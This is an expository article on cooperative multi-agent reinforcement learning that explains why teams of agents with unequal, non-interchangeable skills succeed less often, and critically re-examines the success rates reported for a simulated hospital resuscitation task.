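# Unequal skill in cooperative multi-agent learning: why teams whose members cannot replace one another often succeed less

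## How cooperative agents learn, and when teammates are interchangeable

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act as a team. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a robot, a unit in a video game or a piece of software. The agents share one reward, and nobody tells them beforehand who should do what.

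Most research in the field concerns agents with identical abilities, as Hu, Pu and colleagues point out in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Agents in practical teams often differ in ability. One robot may drive faster than its partner, or only one of them may have a gripper. It then matters which agent does which part of the job, and several experiments have found that such teams succeed less often. Ekpo, La and colleagues saw this in a simulated hospital in *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare* (2025), and linked the drop to agents being "unable to act interchangeably". Judging that explanation requires knowing how such teams learn and what it means for two agents to be interchangeable.

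### One reward, partial views

In a simple example, a storeroom has two dead-end aisles that meet at a door. A parcel lies at the end of each aisle, eight cells from the door. Two robots, A and B, start together in the doorway and move one cell per step. The team earns 1 point if both parcels reach the door within 16 steps, and 0 otherwise. A round trip takes exactly 16 steps, ignoring pickup time, so neither robot can fetch both parcels or make up for a false start. To earn the point, the robots must take different aisles from the first step.

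The usual mathematical model for this kind of problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Its state s fully describes the room at one moment by giving the positions of the robots and parcels and the time remaining. In every step each robot picks one of seven actions (four moves, pick up, put down, wait), and the two choices together form the joint action a. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the room is in state s′ one step later. A reward function R(s, a) assigns the team a single number. An observation function determines what each robot sees of the state, such as the cells within two of its own. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes early reward worth a little more than late reward.

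A policy is a rule that turns one robot's own history of observations and actions into its next action. The aim is to find a set of policies, one per robot, with the highest expected total discounted reward. The shared reward makes this harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. A robot that fetches its parcel on time still gets 0 if its partner is late, and the 0 does not indicate which robot was at fault. The problem of working out how much each agent's action contributed to the team's reward is called credit assignment.

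### Learning alone and learning together

One could treat the team as a single large agent that picks the joint action. Two robots with seven actions each have a manageable 49 joint actions, but ten robots have about 280 million. The controller would also need every robot's view at every moment. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) found that central control failed even in fairly simple two-player mazes, where one agent did the work and the other learned to stay idle.

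At the other extreme, every agent learns by itself and treats its teammates as part of the environment. This scales well, but the environment keeps changing as the teammates learn. If robot A goes left, it earns the point only when B goes right, so the same action in the same situation can have different results, and the odds shift as B learns. Researchers call this non-stationarity. Sunehag and colleagues cite an older result in which independent learners failed at a two-agent problem with only three actions each, because they could not tell a teammate's experiments from chance.

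Most current methods combine centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, which happens in a simulator or laboratory, the learning algorithm has access to the full state and every agent's actions. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations. The experiments in later sections mostly use four algorithms, one that trains agents independently and three that train them centrally.

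Independent Q-learning (IQL) gives each agent its own Q-function, an estimate Q(h, a) of the future reward that follows if the agent takes action a after history h. After each step, the agent moves this estimate a fraction η of the way towards r + γ·max Q(h′, a′), where r is the reward just received, h′ is the history one step later, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Once trained, the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. IQL does not model how agents affect one another, and it may never converge.

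Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) adjusts the policies directly. Each update makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, but can change the policy only by a limited amount. The expectation comes from a critic, a second network that estimates the value of the full state and is used only during training. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reported that MAPPO, with little tuning, matched rival algorithms on four popular benchmarks.

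Value-decomposition networks (VDN) use Q-functions again but train them jointly. The algorithm approximates the team's value as a sum, Q(team) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ), and fits the sum to the team reward. Agents receive no individual rewards; the fitting determines each agent's share. Because the terms are added, the total is highest when each agent picks its own best action, so after training the agents can choose actions separately and still maximize the sum.

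QMIX keeps that last property without requiring the team value to be a sum of the individual values. In *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) feed the individual values into a mixing network whose weights depend on the full state and are never negative. The team value can then be a complicated function of the individual values, but it never falls when one of them rises (∂Q(team)/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i). This is enough for each agent's best action to be part of the best joint action.

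Two toy cases show what these forms can and cannot represent. Take a crate that moves only if both robots lift, so that the team value is 1 when both lift and 0 otherwise. No sum of individual values can reproduce this, because the team values for "both lift" and "both wait" add up to 1 and those for the two mixed choices add up to 0, yet both totals would have to consist of the same four individual values. QMIX can represent this case, for instance by multiplying the individual values. Neither method can represent the two aisles. B's value for "right" has to exceed its value for "left" when A goes left, and the order has to flip when A goes right, but a monotonic mix allows only one order. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes more generally that some problems have no accurate factorisation of this kind. The robots may still learn to split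 up, since execution only needs the top-ranked joint action to be right, but the estimates for the other combinations will be wrong.

### One network for the whole team

In all four algorithms, the agents can have separate networks or share one. Parameter sharing means training one neural network that all agents use as their policy or value function. The network learns from every agent's experience, which speeds up learning. In *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) trace the idea to 1993 and its introduction to deep reinforcement learning to 2017.

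A shared network gives the same output for the same input. This is a problem in the doorway, where both robots see the same thing and so go left with the same probability p. They end up in different aisles with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) treats such ties as a separate difficulty, because identical agents in a symmetric situation act identically.

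The common remedy is an agent identifier, an extra input that identifies the agent the network is controlling. The network can then learn "agent 1 left, agent 2 right" and collect the point every time. Terry and colleagues proved that, with this input, a single function can represent any collection of separate policies. Because each observation includes its agent's number, no two agents share an observation, and the function can look up the number and apply the matching policy. Agents with fewer inputs or actions can have theirs padded to a common size. The proof shows that such a function exists, but training may not find it. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning*, describe behaviour obtained this way as only "apparently" different and as brittle in real-world conditions.

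### When agents can swap places

Terry and colleagues call agents homogeneous if one can reorder them without changing how the game behaves. *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has the same idea in other words: the configuration of the team affects its reward, and the identities of the agents do not. To turn this into a usable test, give each place in the team a number and call it a slot. Slot i has a local state sᵢ (where its robot stands, what it carries), an action aᵢ and a skill profile kᵢ (how fast it drives, whether it can grip). Write s, a and k for the full lists, and M for any reordering of a list. Things that belong to no agent, such as the parcels on the shelves, stay where they are. The agents are interchangeable if, for every M,

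T(Ms′ | Ms, Ma; k) = T(s′ | s, a; k) and R(Ms, Ma; k) = R(s, a; k).

If we exchange the robots' positions and actions but leave each skill with its slot, the result is the same as before, except that the positions are exchanged. The team's reward does not change.

Robots that move at the same speed are interchangeable, but robots with different speeds are not. Suppose robot A moves two cells per step and robot B moves one. If A starts at cell 0, B starts at cell 5 and both drive forward, then after one step A is at cell 2 and B is at cell 6. If they swap starting positions, A moves from 5 to 7 and B moves from 0 to 1. If they were interchangeable, A would have ended at 6 and B at 2.

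When the agents' states and actions are exchanged, the skill list k must stay fixed. If the robots had exchanged speeds along with positions, the slow one would have gone from 5 to 6 and the fast one from 0 to 2, exactly as required. Exchanging everything, including skills, only renames the robots and changes nothing physical. So T(Ms′ | Ms, Ma; Mk) = T(s′ | s, a; k) holds for every team, however different its members are, and a definition that exchanged skills too would class all teams as interchangeable. This mistake is easy to make in practice. Ekpo and colleagues, for example, store their hospital workers' skill levels in the state, so anyone who shuffled that state agent by agent would also shuffle the skills and wrongly find every team interchangeable.

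The formula adapts the homogeneous Markov game of Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games*, which is still in use: *MASkillBlender* (2026), on teams of humanoid robots, has essentially the same definition. Chen and colleagues do not write skills as a separate list, but their examples show that they mean them to stay put. A navigation task with identical agents qualifies. A version in which half the agents are small and fast and the other half big and slow does not, and neither do the battles in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark built on the video game StarCraft II, in which a side mixes different types of unit. (Within such a mixed side, units of the same type can still be interchangeable with one another. The condition then holds for some reorderings and fails for the rest.)

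Chen and colleagues concluded from their definition that, in a homogeneous game where every agent can observe the full state from its own point of view, the best joint policy with parameter sharing is as good as the best one without it. This was the first theoretical justification for parameter sharing, which was already common in the field. However, the result can fail at exact ties, where nothing in the situation, such as position, distinguishes the agents. The two robots in the doorway meet all the conditions of the theorem, yet without an identifier a shared policy succeeds at most half the time, while separate policies always succeed. Equally skilled agents may therefore still need to act differently, although it does not matter which of them takes which aisle.

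The condition is also stricter than may be necessary. If it holds, a swap does not change the team's best possible success rate, but that rate can also stay the same when the condition fails. For example, two robots of different speeds fail the test, but if the deadline leaves either one enough time to do either job, swapping them does not affect the rate.

### Differences of degree and of kind

Chen and colleagues list basketball among their homogeneous games, while Marques and Patrocínio Júnior, in *Impact of Heterogeneity on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use it to illustrate a heterogeneous team. In their example, all players can run, jump, pass and shoot, but some are faster or stronger, and a good team makes use of those differences. The two classifications are compatible because "homogeneous" describes a model of a team, and a model of basketball can include the players' individual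 speeds or leave them out.

Marques and Patrocínio Júnior model agents that have the same abilities at different intensities. All agents have the same sensors and actuators, but each has one filter that changes how sharply it perceives and another that changes how strongly its commands take effect. In a two-against-two football game, some agents turned 30% faster and ran 30% slower, and others did the reverse. Every gain came with a loss elsewhere, so no agent was simply superior. The unequal agents reached higher Elo ratings than identical ones, and in football one took up defence while its partner attacked. Elo ratings measure strength relative to the opponents an agent has met, so they are weak evidence of better play in absolute terms, but these results give no support to the idea that unequal skill is always a handicap.

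A filter can also reduce an ability to zero. In the model, a difference in kind (one agent can, the other cannot) is therefore the extreme case of a difference in degree (one agent does it better). The distinction still matters to the team, because an agent with any skill above zero will eventually finish alone, while an agent with none needs a teammate however much time it has. A deadline can remove this distinction, since a robot too slow to return within 16 steps fails just as one that cannot move would.

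The three kinds of team in the hospital experiments differ along this scale. Ekpo and colleagues rate each agent's skill at each subtask from 0 to 1. The table gives invented figures for an example of each kind of team, assuming that the parcels in the storeroom must be labelled as well as carried.

| Team | Robot A (carrying, labelling) | Robot B (carrying, labelling) | Who could finish alone, given time |
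|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | either |
| Specialised | 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 1 | either, but slowly |
| Forced-cooperation | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | neither |

In a uniform team, every agent has the same skill at every subtask, so coordination can save time but is not needed to finish the job. In a specialised team, every agent can do every subtask and is better at one, so dividing the work helps but is not required. In a forced-cooperation team, which Ekpo and colleagues also call "interdependent", every agent has some subtasks it cannot do. In the hospital, every member of such a team lacks the skill for at least two subtasks. Only the uniform team passes the swap test.

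### Skill and behaviour

Agents can also differ in behaviour, regardless of their abilities. The main division in Bettini and colleagues' taxonomy is between physical and behavioural differences. A team is physically heterogeneous if at least one member differs in hardware or physical constraints, and behaviourally heterogeneous if at least one member differs in software, so that two agents may respond differently to the same input. Behaviourally different agents may share an objective or pursue different ones, and combining the physical and behavioural categories gives five classes of team. The taxonomy does not account for the size of a difference or for abilities that change over time, as when a battery drains.

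For robots, physical differences correspond well to differences in skill. For agents built on language models, skill has to cover more than physical differences, because the model an agent runs on is software but still limits what the agent can do. Here, skill means whether an agent can carry out a subtask, how well or how fast, as determined by its body, tools or model rather than its current policy. Behavioural diversity means that agents act differently, whether or not their skills differ.

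Hu and colleagues divide the differences between agents more finely and define them formally. They use a more general model than the Dec-POMDP, in which each agent may have its own reward. From the functions in this model, they identify five ways two agents can differ: what they observe of a given state, how their own state changes (one may have a lower top speed, for instance), how their actions change the rest of the world, their reward, and their policy. Differences in skill fall under the first three. Rewards do not differ in a team with one shared reward, and differences in policy amount to behavioural diversity.

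These definitions do not quite test whether agents are interchangeable, because they compare two agents at the same state of the whole system and the same joint action. Read literally, they class two identical robots as heterogeneous whenever the robots stand in different places, since the robots then see different cells and move into different cells. The swap test avoids this by putting each robot in the other's position before comparing them. Hu and colleagues may not mind, since they think heterogeneity arises partly from how agents interact with their environment and not only from built-in differences.

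Their more practical contribution is a measure of how much two agents differ. For any of the five functions F, the distance between agents i and j is the average difference between Fᵢ and Fⱼ over all situations x, weighted by how often each occurs: d = ∫ D[Fᵢ(·|x) ‖ Fⱼ(·|x)]·p(x) dx, where D is a distance between probability distributions. In a test scenario with two groups of agents that differed only in top speed, the distances correctly separated the groups. But the weights come from situations that the agents met during training, so a skill that the team never had occasion to use hardly affects the distance. This may partly explain why the measured distances often did not match the actual unit types in the easier StarCraft battles but matched them closely in harder ones. Hu, Pu and colleagues (2025) add, in an appendix to the preprint of the same paper, that when the method has to learn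 from experience without a model of the environment, even identical agents can have a small distance between them. A small distance therefore suggests, but does not prove, that two agents are interchangeable.

Teammates with identical skills can still behave differently. Two identical robots in the storeroom, for example, might learn fixed roles, with A always going left and B always going right. Bettini and colleagues would class them as physically identical, with the same objective but different behaviour, and Hu and colleagues would class them as different in policy. The robots pass the swap test because it concerns only what they can do. But if someone replaces B with a second copy of A, including its policy, both robots go left and the success rate drops from 100% to zero. The new robot has every skill B had, and retraining would restore the old result. Such roles are common. Hu and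 colleagues found that units divided up the work even in StarCraft battles with a single unit type.

The other case is a fast and a slow robot that run the same policy from the same network, without identifiers. Bettini and colleagues also have a class for agents that differ physically but share a behavioural model, and observe that such physical differences are often a constraint that engineers try to work around. Suppose the fast robot covers two cells per step and the slow one covers one, and each starts next to a parcel, one eight cells from the door and the other four. With the fast robot at the far parcel, both arrive after four steps. With the positions exchanged, the fast robot arrives after two steps and the slow one after eight. If the deadline is five steps, the first arrangement succeeds, but no policy can make the second succeed, even if the fast robot turns back to take over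 the load. If the deadline is ten steps, both arrangements succeed and the difference in speed does not affect the outcome. Under either deadline, this pair scores zero on a measure of policy difference.

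## The hospital simulation and its success rates

MARLHospital is a computer simulation in which three learning agents play health workers who must resuscitate a patient. Ekpo and colleagues adapted it from Robotouille, a cooking simulator, because no existing simulator combined medical procedures with adjustable skills and fatigue. They mainly studied how to divide work fairly. Their claim about interchangeability comes from their first experiment, in which they trained three kinds of team with four standard algorithms and counted how often each team completed the treatment.

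### Two tasks and a shared reward

The simulated room has six stations, including the patient's bed, a table and three carts. At each step, an agent can move to a station, pick up, put down or stack an item, treat the patient, or do nothing. In the shorter task, the team has to fetch a board, slide it under the patient and give chest compressions. In the longer task, the team must then also fetch a breathing pump, place it on the patient and give rescue breaths. The order is fixed because compressions require the board and breaths require the pump. The configuration file in the paper's appendix specifies three compressions and two breaths. An episode lasts at most 50 steps and counts as a success only if the team finishes the whole task.

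The fifty-step limit lets a team waste many steps and still succeed. If every action takes one step, a single agent could finish the shorter task in about seven: move to the board, pick it up, move to the patient, slide the board under, and compress three times. The longer task adds about six more.

Agents earn reward for partial progress. The reward at step t is R = H(s_t) − H(s_{t−1}), where H measures how much of the task the team has completed. Without discounting, the rewards in an episode sum to the final value of H minus its starting value, so a team that places the board and then gets stuck still earns some reward. All agents share this reward, so the credit assignment problem remains.

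Each agent receives 58 yes-or-no inputs covering the patient's condition, the three agents' locations, what each is holding, how skilled each is at compressions and breaths, and which actions are currently available. An agent therefore does not need trial and error to find out which teammate is the expert, but it still has to learn how to use that information.

### The skills of the three teams

The appendix lists each agent's skill level for four treatments: compressions, breaths, defibrillator shocks, and medicine. The paper's formal definition puts skill between 0 and 1, but its configuration files use whole numbers from 0 to 3. The table shows the four levels in that order and their sum over the whole team.

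| Team | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 12 |
| Specialised | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2, 1 | 16 |
| Forced-cooperation | 3, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 2, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 2, 1 | 10 |

Ekpo and colleagues do not explain the skill levels, but the specialists' levels (3 for compressions, 2 for breaths, 2 for shocks) equal the number of repetitions the patient needs. An agent's level is probably the number of repetitions it completes in one action, so a specialist finishes in one step what takes a level-1 agent two or three. An agent at level 0 cannot give the treatment at all. Skill levels apply only to treatments, and every agent can move around and carry items. The agents' inputs classify skill as unskilled, beginner or expert, so the uniform team appears to consist of three beginners. The experiment did not include a team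 of three experts.

Each member of the specialised team is at least as good at every treatment as a member of the uniform team, and better at one. Unless higher skill is somehow a disadvantage, any plan that works for the uniform team also works for the specialised team, and at least as fast. If the specialised team still succeeds less often, lower skill cannot be the reason.

The forced-cooperation team has less total skill than the uniform team, but the difference varies by treatment. Its skill levels for compressions add up to 3, as in the uniform team, but one agent has all of that skill. Its levels for breaths add up to 2 instead of 3. Neither task involves shocks or medicine, so agent 3, the specialist in shocks, can only carry things.

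The forced-cooperation team does not have to cooperate in the shorter task, because agent 1 can fetch the board, place it and give all the compressions without help, probably in fewer steps than any member of the uniform team would need. Only the longer task requires two agents, agent 1 for the compressions and agent 2 for the breaths. Half of the comparison between the uniform and forced-cooperation teams therefore uses a task that one agent could do alone.

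### Training and testing

Ekpo and colleagues trained each team with IQL, in which every agent learns by itself, and with the centrally trained algorithms MAPPO, VDN and QMIX. IQL, VDN and QMIX, which can reuse stored experience, trained for 2 million steps, while MAPPO, which needs fresh experience for its updates, trained for 20 million. They ran each set-up four times, each with a different random seed, and used 100 episodes for each evaluation.

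All four algorithms used parameter sharing, so agents with very different abilities ran on the same network. The experiment included no teams with separate networks for comparison, so it is unclear whether sharing made the unequal teams perform worse. Ekpo and colleagues tuned the algorithms' settings for each task, but they do not mention tuning them for each type of team, and settings that suit three identical agents may not suit three different ones.

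The paper's definition of the success rate is ambiguous. Performance "across all evaluation episodes" could mean performance in the tests at the end of training or in every test along the way. If the rate includes the earlier tests, a team that learned slowly would score lower than one that learned quickly, even if the two ended up equally good.

According to the listed settings, QMIX agents acted randomly 10% of the time during evaluation, while IQL and VDN agents never did. This handicap may explain part of the gap between QMIX and VDN. It may also have hurt the forced-cooperation team more than the others, since nobody could cover for agent 1 when it acted randomly.

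### Which team did worst

The next table gives the share of test episodes in which each team completed its task.

| Task | Algorithm | Uniform | Specialised | Forced-cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressions | IQL | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| | MAPPO | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| | VDN | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| | QMIX | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Compressions and breaths | IQL | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| | MAPPO | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
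| | VDN | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| | QMIX | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Compressions, with fatigue | IQL | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| | MAPPO | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| | VDN | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| | QMIX | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Ekpo and colleagues write that the forced-cooperation teams had "the lowest success rates across all algorithms", and they attribute this to a "coordination burden" that comes from unequal skills. They make this claim before they discuss fatigue, so the fair test of it is the eight rows without fatigue.

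In both the shorter and the longer task, VDN and QMIX succeed most often with the uniform team, less often with the specialised team and least often with the forced-cooperation team. VDN's success rate falls from 0.85 with the uniform team to 0.70 with the forced-cooperation team in the shorter task, and from 0.80 to 0.61 in the longer one. QMIX's falls about twice as far, from 0.84 to 0.54 and from 0.78 to 0.40.

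The statement about all algorithms is wrong, though it holds for the two that learned the tasks best. With IQL, the specialised team did much worse than the forced-cooperation team in the shorter task (0.21 against 0.51) and practically never completed the longer one. MAPPO hardly learned either task, despite ten times as much training. Its two teams tied at 0.02 in the shorter task and differed by one percentage point in the longer one. Averaged over the four algorithms, specialised and forced-cooperation teams had almost the same success rates, at 0.43 and 0.44 in the shorter task and 0.34 and 0.33 in the longer one.

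The results better support the more modest claim that the uniform team did best. It has the highest rate in seven of the eight rows and ties for the highest in the other. If team type made no difference and the rows were independent, the uniform team would have about a 1 in 2,200 chance (1 in 3⁷) of coming first in all seven. The rows may not be fully independent, because the longer task contains the shorter one, but luck is still an unlikely explanation.

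The most telling comparison in the table is between the uniform and specialised teams, although Ekpo and colleagues emphasise forced cooperation. The specialised team could have followed any plan that worked for the uniform team's three beginners, but it scored lower with every algorithm, apart from one tie near zero. With IQL, the loss was 43 percentage points in the shorter task and 46 in the longer one, because the algorithm failed to find or keep a good plan that was available. With VDN, the loss was only 6 points in each task, so its size seems to depend heavily on how the agents learn.

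### The missing error bars

The table has no error bars, so it is hard to judge how reliable the individual differences are. The paper's significance tests on these runs compare algorithms, not teams. In the compression task, VDN was significantly better than MAPPO (p = 0.0052), while MAPPO and QMIX did not differ significantly. The second result is odd because, without fatigue, QMIX beat MAPPO by at least 52 points with every team. Either the results varied enormously between seeds, or the test included the runs with fatigue, where MAPPO did much better. The paper does not specify which runs the test included.

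Suppose the success rates of different seeds have a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error of the difference between two four-seed averages is then √(0.10²/4 + 0.10²/4) ≈ 0.07. In the shorter task, VDN's drop of 0.15 from the uniform to the forced-cooperation team would be about two standard errors, and QMIX's drop of 0.30 about four. With a standard deviation of 0.20, the drops would be only about one and two standard errors, and VDN's could easily be chance.

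The larger value is plausible. Later in the paper, Ekpo and colleagues report spreads for shorter runs of 1 million steps, most of which included a penalty for dividing the work unfairly. The spread was often below 0.10 but reached 0.18 in several cases and 0.44 in one. In three comparisons between equally skilled and specialised teams, the equally skilled team scored higher each time, with 0.12 against 0.10, 0.25 against 0.07, and 0.19 against 0.16. This agrees with the main table, but even the largest of these gaps (0.25 ± 0.18 against 0.07 ± 0.04) could be due to chance with only four seeds. The 0.19 result may come from a single run, because the appendix gives its spread as "nan" ("not a number"), which software typically returns for the standard deviation of one value.

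### What fatigue changed

Health workers giving chest compressions swap every two minutes because they tire. To imitate this, the simulator can give each agent a store of energy. Each compression uses some of it, and an agent regains a little in every step it doesn't compress, up to a maximum. An agent with too little energy for a compression has to rest. In the first eight rows of the table, compressions use no energy. In the last four, each compression uses 3 units, and a resting agent regains 1 unit per step.

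If an agent at level 1 starts with exactly 3 units of energy, it compresses once, rests for three steps, and compresses again, so it gives its three compressions in steps 1, 5 and 9. Three such agents who take turns need only three steps. Sharing the work saves six steps, which is not much when the limit is 50. Ekpo and colleagues do not state how much energy the agents start with or can store in this condition, and with a large enough reserve, no agent would have to rest.

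Under fatigue, the ranking of the teams no longer holds. The specialised team did best with IQL, at 0.80, and with MAPPO, at 0.97, the highest rate in the table. With VDN the forced-cooperation team came first, at 0.85, but only one percentage point ahead of the uniform team. With QMIX the uniform team stayed in front. The forced-cooperation team was last with IQL and MAPPO, and the specialised team was last with VDN and QMIX. These four rows alone give little reason to think that unequal skill is a disadvantage.

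Fatigue raised the success rate in seven of the twelve cases, most of all with MAPPO, whose specialised team went from 0.02 to 0.97. This is also strange, because fatigue only takes options away. An agent that never tires can still choose to rest, so a team of such agents can do anything a tiring team can.

Ekpo and colleagues suggest that fatigue makes the agents take turns, which simplifies coordination and perhaps credit assignment. The forced-cooperation team is a counterexample. Only agent 1 can give compressions, so the agents cannot take turns at it, but the team still did better with fatigue under every algorithm: its success rate rose from 0.51 to 0.58 with IQL, from 0.02 to 0.57 with MAPPO, from 0.70 to 0.85 with VDN and from 0.54 to 0.63 with QMIX. The uniform team, which is ideally suited to taking turns, improved only with MAPPO and got slightly worse with the other three.

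If a level of 3 does mean three compressions per action, agent 1 needs only one action and has no reason to rest afterwards, so fatigue should have made almost no difference to the forced-cooperation team. This makes the team's higher scores harder to explain. They could come from random variation between seeds or from some difference in training that the paper does not report. Faster learning is another possible explanation. Ekpo and colleagues observe that agents tended to learn faster with fatigue, which would raise the success rate if it covers tests throughout training. The paper does not test why they learned faster.

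### MAPPO's place in the comparison

The paper also concludes that centralised training worked best, a conclusion that depends on how it classifies MAPPO. Its description of the algorithms correctly lists MAPPO among those with centralised training. In the results, however, Ekpo and colleagues treat VDN's lead over MAPPO as evidence that centralised training is better, as though MAPPO's agents had learned independently.

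When MAPPO is correctly grouped with the centralised algorithms, the pattern disappears. Without fatigue, the two best algorithms and the worst one all used centralised training, and IQL, the only independent learner, ranked between them in almost every case. With fatigue and a specialised team, IQL beat both VDN and QMIX. VDN's success rate stayed between 0.61 and 0.85 in all nine set-ups, but this result for one algorithm does not show that centralised training in general protects a team against the effects of unequal skill.

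### How well the teams could have done

Judging whether a team coordinated badly requires knowing its ceiling, the success rate of the best joint policy it could follow. A team that reaches 0.70 when its ceiling is 0.70 has no coordination problem. Ekpo and colleagues do not report a ceiling for any of their teams, so their table alone cannot show that the forced-cooperation team scored lower because of a coordination burden.

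The fatigue results set a lower limit on what a team can achieve without fatigue, because a rested team can do anything a tired team can. If the runs differed in nothing else, the specialised team's ceiling in the shorter task without fatigue must be about 0.97 or higher, so MAPPO's 0.02 with that team was a failure to learn. Similarly, VDN reached 0.85 with the forced-cooperation team under fatigue, so the 0.70 it reached without fatigue was below what that team could do. Agent 1 needs only about five actions to finish the shorter task alone, which points to the same conclusion.

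The table has no success rates with fatigue for the longer task, but a later experiment in the same simulator gives limited evidence of how well unequal teams can do. In *AdaFair-MARL*, Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025) trained three agents with differing skills using plain QMIX and reached a success rate of 0.83 ± 0.02 over five seeds. This is higher than QMIX achieved with any team in the earlier paper (0.78 uniform, 0.60 specialised, 0.40 forced-cooperation), and it took 1.25 million training steps instead of 2 million. The comparison is loose because the later paper does not state the agents' skill levels and used different training settings, such as a learning rate that shrank over time. But if those agents resembled either of the earlier unequal teams, that team could have succeeded far more often, and its low score was due more to the training than to its members' skills.

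## Telling lost ability from worse coordination

A team with unequal skills may succeed less often because its members could not match the uniform team even with perfect teamwork, or because they make poorer use of the abilities they have. Comparing each team's success rate with its ceiling, the rate it would reach with perfect teamwork, distinguishes these causes.

### Splitting the gap

Write V for the success rate a team achieves and V* for its ceiling. The subscript U marks the uniform team and F the unequal one. The gap between them splits into two parts:

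V_U − V_F = (V*_U − V*_F) + [(V*_F − V_F) − (V*_U − V_U)].

This equation always holds because both ceilings cancel on the right-hand side. V*_U − V*_F is the lost ability, the gap that would remain if both teams played as well as they could. The part in square brackets is the coordination burden, which is how much further the unequal team falls short of its ceiling than the uniform team does. Each team's shortfall is V* − V. We subtract the uniform team's shortfall because equally skilled agents also miss their ceiling, for instance when training ends too early.

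The same gap of 20 percentage points can have very different causes, as these invented figures show.

| Unequal team | V*_U | V_U | V*_F | V_F | Lost ability | Coordination burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less able, coordinates equally well | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Equally able, coordinates worse | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| More able, coordinates much worse | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.30 |

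The hospital's specialised team has a ceiling at least as high as the uniform team's. Its lost ability is therefore zero or negative, and the burden accounts for at least the whole gap.

However, the burden is what remains after subtraction, so it includes everything that keeps the unequal team further from its ceiling. Some of that may have little to do with coordination, such as algorithm settings that happen to suit identical agents. Training a single learner that sees the full state and picks every agent's action can help narrow it down. If V_C is this learner's success rate, each team's shortfall splits again into V* − V_C, which reflects how hard the task is to learn at all, and V_C − V, which reflects what the agents lose by learning and acting separately. One weakness of this method is that a central learner can do worse than separate ones, as Sunehag and colleagues found in their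 mazes, which would make V_C − V negative.

### Finding the ceiling

For a small problem, an exact planner can compute V* by searching all joint policies. For larger problems, a bound on V* is often enough. If a hand-written plan for the team succeeds at rate S, then V* is at least S. An optimal central controller with a full view of the state gives an upper bound, since it can do anything the separate agents can and has more information. A central controller that has learned from experience gives neither bound, because it may beat V* by seeing more or fall below V* by learning badly.

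Running the unequal team with a script can be enough to show a burden. No ceiling exceeds 1, so the burden is at least S_F + (V_U − V_F) − 1. If the scripted team succeeds 95% of the time and the learned uniform team's success rate is 15 points higher than the learned unequal team's, the burden is at least 10 points, whatever the uniform team's ceiling is. Such a script would have been easy to write for the hospital's compression task, which one expert can do alone.

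In *Certifying cooperation*, Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026) used an exact planner to analyse layouts in the Laser Learning Environment, a grid world in which agents collect gems and walk to exits. Coloured laser beams kill any agent of a different colour, but an agent of the same colour can stand in the beam and block it while others pass, so colour works like a skill that some agents have and others lack. The researchers translated the rules of each layout, with a time limit, into a logical formula that has a solution exactly when the team can win. By adding conditions to the formula, they could check whether a layout requires cooperation, meaning that every winning plan involves one agent shielding another, or merely permits it, meaning that only some winning plans do.

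This game involves no chance, so a planner with full information could always get every agent to finish a solvable layout. Molinghen and colleagues trained agents with five algorithms and tested them on new layouts. The rate at which all agents finished reached 0.788 on layouts the team could win without cooperating, but never exceeded 0.004 on layouts that required cooperation. Lost ability cannot explain this difference, because every layout was winnable. But the experiment compares layouts rather than teams, and layouts that require shielding may also be harder in other ways.

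### How contributions combine

Whether unequal skill lowers the best result a team can achieve depends on how its members' contributions combine. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, describe three types of task from the standard classification, which the psychologist Ivan Steiner published in 1972. In an additive task, such as pulling a weight, the result is the sum of the members' contributions. In a disjunctive task, such as solving a problem, one good answer is enough, so the group can do as well as its best member. In a conjunctive task, every member has to succeed. Their example is a roped party of climbers, which is only as fast as its slowest member.

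Suppose two teams each have three agents, and each agent makes one independent attempt at a step. In one team, each agent succeeds with probability 0.7. In the other, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, which also average 0.7.

| What counts | Skills 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | Skills 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All three steps succeed | 0.343 | 0.315 |
| At least two succeed | 0.784 | 0.800 |
| At least one succeeds | 0.973 | 0.985 |
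| Average number of successes | 2.1 | 2.1 |

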